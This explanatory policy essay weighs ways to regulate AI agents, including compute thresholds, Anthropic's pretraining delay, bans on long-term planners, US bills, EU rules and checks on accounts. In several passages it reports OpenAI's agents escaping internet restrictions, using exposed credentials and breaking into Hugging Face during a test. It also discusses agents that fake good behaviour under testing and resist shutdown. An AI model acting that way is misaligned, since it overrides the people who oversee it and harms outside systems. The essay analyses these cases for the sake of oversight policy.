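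Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, expressed the margin in "effective compute", training computation adjusted for better methods. Anthropic would test again after every fourfold increase, and aimed for tests that would raise an alarm while a model's effective compute was still a factor of six below the dangerous level. Under its 2024 framework, Google DeepMind aimed to test again after every sixfold increase and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. Both companies have since revised these rules. Davidson and colleagues' review suggests that a sixfold buffer was too small, because a single good technique could have used it all up.

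A developer can also apply stricter safeguards before a test shows that they are necessary. Anthropic did this in May 2025 with Claude Opus 4, because it couldn't rule out that the model would help people make biological or chemical weapons. The developer then doesn't have to predict how good later scaffolds will be, but customers have to put up with safeguards that may be unnecessary.

All of these margins depend on the developer being able to respond to the results of the next test, for example by restricting access. After an open release it can't, so the margin would have to cover years of better scaffolds, and nobody can reliably forecast that far ahead.

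Some critics doubt that tests can support such decisions. In an essay reported by Common Dreams, Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argue that neither scientists nor regulators can reliably determine a model's potential dangers. They say that approving models one by one could let companies continue dangerous work with official approval. If they are right, a crude limit on training has an advantage over a sophisticated test, because a regulator can at least check whether a company has obeyed it.

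### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November 2026, alongside an essay outlining possible legislation, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Mint's *Why is Anthropic delaying its next AI model until 2027?* reports that the start moved from November to January, and that Anthropic may postpone it again if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety and security. Anthropic wanted time to protect its weights better and to improve the model's alignment (how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend), and was not responding to a particular breach.

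A delay at this stage takes effect before the predictor exists, when there is nothing to steal or misuse. But it binds only Anthropic, and outsiders can't easily check it. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post from Tech Trenches, points out that Anthropic's own documents are the only source for both the original date and the new one. The post does accept that the schedule changed in some way. Anthropic's share prospectus of 26 October had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" to guard against theft of the weights, and a false statement there would carry legal risk.

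The delay also leaves Anthropic's existing models unaffected, including Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which the company released on 9 November. GPT-5 showed how much a developer can gain from reinforcement learning without a larger pretraining run, so Anthropic's agents could keep improving in the meantime. Mynavi News reports that small-scale internal research continues. It also reports that Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, mainly from its reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference teams, and is moving more than 100 others. These moves probably slow its work on agents more than the delay does.

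### Few developers, many users

Regulators can find the developers of large models fairly easily. If a chip performs $4\times10^{14}$ useful operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, training a model with $10^{25}$ operations would occupy 10,000 chips for about a month and cost around $14 million. The suppliers of the chips, the building and the electricity all keep records that an inspector could ask to see. By contrast, a person who writes a six-line planner at home leaves almost no trace. The number of large-model developers will grow as chips get cheaper, though. Epoch AI had already counted more than 30 models above $10^{25}$ operations by June 2025.

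A rule about the predictor also covers every scaffold built around it. If a developer delays releasing a model that could plan a serious cyberattack, no customer can build an agent on it, whatever software the customer writes. This advantage is greatest when the rule limits what the model can do. Training a model to behave well also affects every scaffold in principle, but if Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young are right, good behaviour in conversation may not carry over to all of them.

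The same breadth means that these rules also restrict harmless uses. A model that can help plan a cyberattack can also translate contracts and find faults in a hospital's software, and a pause on the model would delay all of these uses. A rule about affordances could leave most of them unaffected. If only one use in 100,000 is dangerous, the pause delays 99,999 harmless uses to prevent it. That could still be worthwhile if the dangerous use might kill millions of people, so the case for a pause depends on how severe the worst outcomes are and whether a narrower rule would prevent them.

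Amodei also objects that a full pause would let authoritarian states build advanced AI first. Sanders and Casar's bill calls for international agreements to prevent this. Without them, an American threshold applies to companies that operate in the United States but not to models trained elsewhere, which Americans may be able to download.

Rules about new predictors can also do little about those already in circulation. The department that the bill would create could order a dangerous system disconnected from the internet. That would work for a model on a company's servers but not for copies on thousands of private computers. Even if every developer stopped training new models, people could keep building better agents from the ones they had already downloaded.

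## Rules and safeguards aimed at agents and their developers

To reach agents built from existing models, some researchers would restrict agents directly, and three bills in the US Congress try to do so.

### A ban on long-term planners

*Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, 2024), an article in *Science*, makes the strictest proposal. The group includes Bengio and Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook. They would forbid developers to build sufficiently capable "long-term planning agents". Such an agent is an algorithm designed to produce plans, and it prefers whichever plan it expects to serve a given goal better over a long period.

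This definition describes a planner and doesn't depend on the size of the predictor. AIXI fits it if its last cycle is far in the future. The email program doesn't, because it plans only as far as the customer's next answer. A language model can fit it without any search code if reinforcement learning has trained it on long tasks. Cohen and colleagues leave out systems that only imitate people, even though people plan. They include systems that imitate a long-term agent trained by reinforcement learning.

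An agent that pursues a goal for years has a reason to stop people from switching it off or changing the goal. Cohen and colleagues think that tests are unlikely to reveal this in a sufficiently capable agent. If testers give the agent a real chance to escape their control, the test itself is dangerous. If they don't, an agent that recognises the test can behave well until it has a real chance to escape.

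OpenAI's agents illustrated the danger when they broke into Hugging Face during a test. But they misbehaved fairly openly, and METR could read their reasoning afterwards, so tests can still catch agents of that ability. The ban is meant for later agents that could hide their intentions. Regulators would have to decide when an agent becomes "sufficiently capable" without relying on the tests that Cohen and colleagues distrust.

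Cohen and colleagues propose mandatory reporting and production controls for resources such as large trained models that a developer could turn into planning agents. Their rule forbids a planner, but regulators would enforce it largely by tracking predictors. Enforcement would work best against long, expensive reinforcement learning in a few large data centres, and badly against someone who downloads a model and trains it on a few hundred tasks.

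### Measuring autonomy instead

*AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) agrees that nobody should build advanced long-term planners, but proposes that regulators look at the sequences of actions an agent carries out on its own instead of using compute thresholds. It argues that compute thresholds miss computation at the time of use, and that training and use may become hard to tell apart. For example, an agent could work out a plan slowly and then train a faster part of itself to do similar tasks without planning.

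A regulator could use the scaffold's records to count how many actions an agent takes between human approvals. An email agent that waits for approval after each draft takes one, while an agent that manages an account for a year may take thousands. But a company could satisfy a simple limit on this number by having an employee click "continue" after every hundred actions without reading them.

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), Margaret Mitchell and colleagues at Hugging Face rank AI systems by how much of the program the model controls, and argue for a ban on only the highest level. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. At successive levels above that, the model chooses which branch of the program to run, which tools to call, and whether to run another step. At the highest level, it writes and runs new code beyond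 limits that a person has set in advance.

They argue that risks to people grow as people hand over control. One of their examples is from 1980, when American computers wrongly reported that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were on their way. People checked the report against other warning systems and found that it was false. The example is a good reason to keep people in charge of nuclear weapons, but a much weaker reason to stop an agent from repairing a website unsupervised.

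The ban would also be hard to apply to coding agents, which routinely write and run new code. Most of them would be legal if a sealed virtual machine counts as a limit set in advance, but otherwise the ban would cover much of what Cursor and GitHub sell.

### Three American bills

The bills in Congress would allow agents and attach conditions to them.

| Bill | Whom it binds | Main requirement | How the government would enforce it | Status in early December 2026 |
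|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI AGENT Act | Providers of agents that act for users on large online platforms, and the platforms | Register the agent and act in the user's interest | Removal from the register, fines | In the Senate since 21 July |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | Federal agencies and contractors | Follow new standards for finding, identifying and stopping agents | Mainly through federal purchasing | In the House since September |
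| AI Agent Accountability Act | Developers and operators of agents | Take reasonable care that agents don't hack | Criminal charges, civil suits, court orders | Announced on 1 October |

*AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft that Senator Mark Warner's office published in June, is as much a competition bill as a safety bill. It would require any platform with more than 50 million American customers to provide an interface for agents that act on a user's behalf, which would give those agents more ways to act. An agent's provider would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, before using the interface. Even someone running an agent only for themselves would have to register.

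The FTC could let providers register by vouching for themselves and would then have 180 days to evaluate each registration. An agent might therefore operate for almost six months before anyone checked its provider's claims.

A registered agent would have to act with the care of a prudent person, record its actions in real time, and avoid benefiting itself at the user's expense. It couldn't pass its authority to another company's agent without the user's specific permission. No contract could waive these duties, and the FTC would count each affected user as a separate violation when setting a fine.

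However, the agent would owe these duties to its user. Suppose the company in the email example sends its messages through a large mail service. The company is the user, and the false warning about deleted files earns it money, so the agent may have served its user well. The draft protects the customer mainly by letting a platform cut off an agent that repeatedly facilitates fraud. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) reports that Warner formally introduced the bill, as S. 5051, on the day OpenAI disclosed its agents' role in the Hugging Face attack.

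Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler wrote the Stop Rogue AI Act for organisations that don't know which agents are running on their networks. Under the bill, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would write standards for keeping a continuous inventory of agents, verifying who built and operates each one, monitoring them, and revoking their access at any time. Gottheimer's office lists network-security companies among the bill's supporters in *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026).

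*New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the bill's standards would be voluntary for most organisations, though the bill would press companies bidding for federal contracts to meet them. NIST would have a year to write the standards. Gottheimer therefore exaggerates when he claims, in IANS's *US lawmakers seek controls on rogue AI* (2026), that the bill puts a driver's licence on every agent in the country.

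An inventory of agents would help a hospital whose employee had installed one without telling anyone. It would have added little at OpenAI, where staff knew that the agents were running and let the test continue after an alarm. An intruder's agent also won't be in the victim's inventory, although the monitoring might detect it.

The AI Agent Accountability Act, from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy, addresses harm after it happens. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* says the bill would extend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. An operator would be liable for knowingly running an agent that recklessly causes damage. A developer would be liable for failing to provide reasonable safeguards if it knew, or had reason to know, that its agent could hack.

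Current law generally requires intent, which is hard to prove when nobody told the agent to break in. Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), a law firm's guide for businesses, describes this as the gap the bill is meant to close. Under the bill's standard, a case about Hugging Face would probably have depended on whether OpenAI's safeguards were reasonable. OpenAI knew that its models could hack, because it was measuring that ability, and it had switched off some protections. It could respond that it had tried to isolate the agents.

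This bill is the only one of the three that could punish a company for how it built an agent that someone else misuses. Its effect on a developer that publishes a model's weights is less clear. Since users can remove the safeguards, a court would have to decide whether publishing the weights of a model that can hack was itself unreasonable.

Courts may answer some of these questions before Congress does. A nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, has sued OpenAI under California's computer-fraud law. Florida's attorney general has sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, and wants a court to bar the company from developing new models without guardrails that a third party has approved. Dickinson Wright notes that American agency law treats a computer program as a tool of the person using it, so a company can't escape responsibility by blaming its agent. But one large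 AI provider's contract terms now make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes. Such terms can shift the cost of a civil suit from one company to another, but not criminal guilt.

None of the three bills is likely to pass before this Congress ends in January. Democrats will then control both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). President Trump has repeatedly rejected new AI regulation. Overriding a veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member voted, so Democrats would need the support of up to 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Hawley's and Lawler's bills show that some Republicans want rules for agents, but those rules might be narrow. Lawler told reporters that "a pause is not a safeguard" and that the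 United States must not slow down while others speed up.

### Agents built on another company's model in Europe

The EU AI Act distinguishes models from systems. A model becomes part of a system when someone adds other components, such as a user interface, so an agent built around a language model is a system. If a French company builds its email agent on an OpenAI model, OpenAI keeps the duties for the model, and the French company has those for the system.

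The French company's duties depend mostly on what the agent is for. An agent that screens job applicants or decides who gets a loan is "high-risk", so its provider will have to manage risks, keep logs and make human oversight possible. Those duties did not yet apply in December 2026. An agent that sends renewal emails isn't high-risk, and its provider mainly has to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system.

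The Act also bans AI systems that use deceptive techniques to distort people's decisions, but only if this causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm. The false warning is certainly deceptive, but it is doubtful whether an unwanted subscription is a significant harm. The customer might therefore have to rely on ordinary consumer law.

Writing a scaffold doesn't change the model's parameters, so the French company doesn't take on any of the model provider's duties. Even retraining the model as an agent would rarely reach the Commission's one-third limit. The main rules on severe risks from agents therefore fall on the developer of the predictor. Developers can sign the code of practice that accompanies the Act to help show that they comply. Signatories agree to consider the tools their models may have and to use scaffolds in their tests. A developer can test its model with the scaffolds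 it knows about, but not with every scaffold a customer might write.

### OpenAI's pause on tool use

In late September 2026, after an agent in training got past a restriction on its internet access, OpenAI paused "training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. Inference is the ordinary running of a trained model. The wording leaves unclear whether training without tools also stopped. Either way, the most capable models could still answer questions without tools, and the pause didn't cover less capable models. OpenAI resumed work on 1 October, without live internet access.

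For a few days, OpenAI limited its strongest models to nearly prediction-only deployment without retraining them or deleting anything. A company that runs a model on its own servers can withdraw the model's tools from every scaffold at once and restore them just as quickly. Restricting tools is therefore a more flexible way to control agents than restricting pretraining, where a decision may take months to affect what agents can do.

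Taking away a model's browser and code runner also stops most of the reinforcement learning that turns it into a planner. But the model keeps what it has already learned, so any bad behavior it learned will return when the tools do, unless the developer has addressed it.

Resuming without live internet was a compromise. An agent can still practise programming on an isolated machine and research on saved web pages, but not tasks that involve a changing website or a customer who writes back. The rule protects outsiders only if the barrier works, and OpenAI's agents had already got past such barriers more than once.

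The pause is weak evidence about whether governments could impose such a rule. OpenAI itself chose the date, the models and the meaning of "tool-use", and outsiders couldn't easily check what it had stopped. OpenAI also had legal reasons to appear careful. Dickinson Wright reports that the company now cites its slower development in its defence against the California lawsuit. The pause also doesn't show how much harm it prevented, because nobody knows what the agents would have done in those few days. And a company can't withdraw the tools from a model that people have downloaded.

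### Accounts, passwords and servers

If rules about agents depended on finding every loop that someone writes at home, they would be unenforceable.

But a loop needs access to something outside itself before it can do harm. As Dickinson Wright points out, a useful agent needs credentials, accounts, access to systems and sometimes payment details. Other people provide most of these. A bank, a mail service or a cloud company can refuse an agent without finding its author, and there are far fewer large platforms than possible authors. Warner's draft uses this control by letting platforms deny access to an agent whose provider hasn't registered.

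To check an agent, a platform needs to be able to identify it. Tech Policy Press describes a proposal by Alan Chan, Noam Kolt and colleagues to give agents IDs before deployment. A mail service could then block an abusive agent and trace it to its operator. Some supporters of the Stop Rogue AI Act want to build this kind of identification on the domain name system, the internet's existing address book.

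Such checks mostly make misuse more expensive. Suppose a mail service detects and closes 99% of the accounts that unregistered agents open, and each account costs a swindler $5 to set up. A thousand attempts cost $5,000 and leave ten working accounts, so each working account costs $500. The checks therefore make a fraud that earns $50 per account unprofitable, but not one that earns $5,000.

A second check could apply where models are hosted. Llama 3.1 405B takes up 810 gigabytes, so it needs at least 11 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. At $2 an hour per chip, that costs about $16,000 a month. Most people would have to rent the chips from a company that knows who pays the bill, and a law could require that company to verify its customers and investigate complaints. This check becomes less effective as smaller models improve, because they can run on a home computer.

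Some attacks don't require an account, because anyone can send requests to a public website. OpenAI's agents scanned the United Nations' website more than 16,500 times, according to Dickinson Wright. The agents also used credentials that other people had left exposed, and a stolen password passes the same check as a legitimate one. An agent that logs in through an ordinary web browser with its owner's password may look like its owner. Platforms could look for inhuman speed, but an agent can avoid that detection by slowing down.

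At a Senate hearing in September, METR's president, Chris Painter, said that agents often work too fast and do too much for people to supervise them in detail, so companies use AI systems to monitor other AI systems. *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) reports that he asked for more public information about how well such safeguards work. Warner's draft lets platforms use a simple automatic safeguard, a reasonable limit on how many requests an agent makes, which would slow down a swarm of agents even if each had a valid account.

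Checks on accounts and hosting work well against fraud, spam and unauthorised purchases, because the agent needs a service that someone else controls. They are much less effective against an agent that can find a weakness in the service and break in.

### Rules for the whole company

A rule about products wouldn't have covered the unreleased research model that led the attack on Hugging Face. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes regulating the companies that develop the most powerful AI, rather than individual models or uses. The law could identify these companies by, for example, their spending on AI research and development.

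A spending threshold would cover pretraining, reinforcement learning, scaffolds and internal tests, so the regulator wouldn't have to decide which of them made an agent dangerous. It would also have covered both GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, regardless of which took more computation to train. But it wouldn't cover a small company that builds a dangerous agent from an open-weight model. It also determines only who must follow the law, so legislators would still have to decide what the law should require.

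Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in July. According to Lieu's office, it would generally cover systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power, at companies that earn at least $500 million a year from them. The companies would have to be able to stop a model, suspend accounts and shut the system down completely.

At the chip prices used earlier, $100 million buys about $7\times10^{25}$ operations, which is between the European and Californian thresholds. As chips get cheaper, the bill would exempt increasingly large training runs unless Congress adjusted the dollar figure.

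Ignoring an emergency shutdown order could cost a company up to $20 million a day. At that rate, 25 days of refusal would cost a full year's revenue for a company with annual revenue of $500 million, but 1% for a company with $50 billion. A shutdown would stop every agent that depends on the company's servers, including harmless ones in hospitals.

In September, the heads of the leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord with Trump that provides for internal and external auditors. Senator Richard Blumenthal told a hearing that month that companies could stop considering themselves morally bound by it. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute wants a law requiring audits of all developers of leading models.

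Anthropic has also asked for federal legislation. It proposes that developers secure their whole development environment, which would protect the predictor's weights, the tools for training agents and the finished agents. Amodei argued for pacing development through law and against a full pause in his outline of 30 November, which accompanied the delay to Anthropic's next pretraining run.

Hawley distrusts proposals from the industry. In September he objected to giving AI companies a role in writing their own regulations, or an antitrust exemption that would let them collaborate. MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* reports that he would rather make them pay for the damage they cause. His suspicion is reasonable, since a company can gain by proposing duties it already meets and its rivals don't. But liability applies only after the damage is done, and no company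 could pay for the worst outcomes its own executives describe.

Westover and Sheffield's objection to approving models one by one applies less to some company-wide rules. For example, a law could require a company to pause a test after an alarm like the one at OpenAI in June until an outside auditor agrees that the company has fixed the cause. The auditor could check that the test had stopped without knowing how dangerous the model was, although deciding when to restart it would still take judgment.
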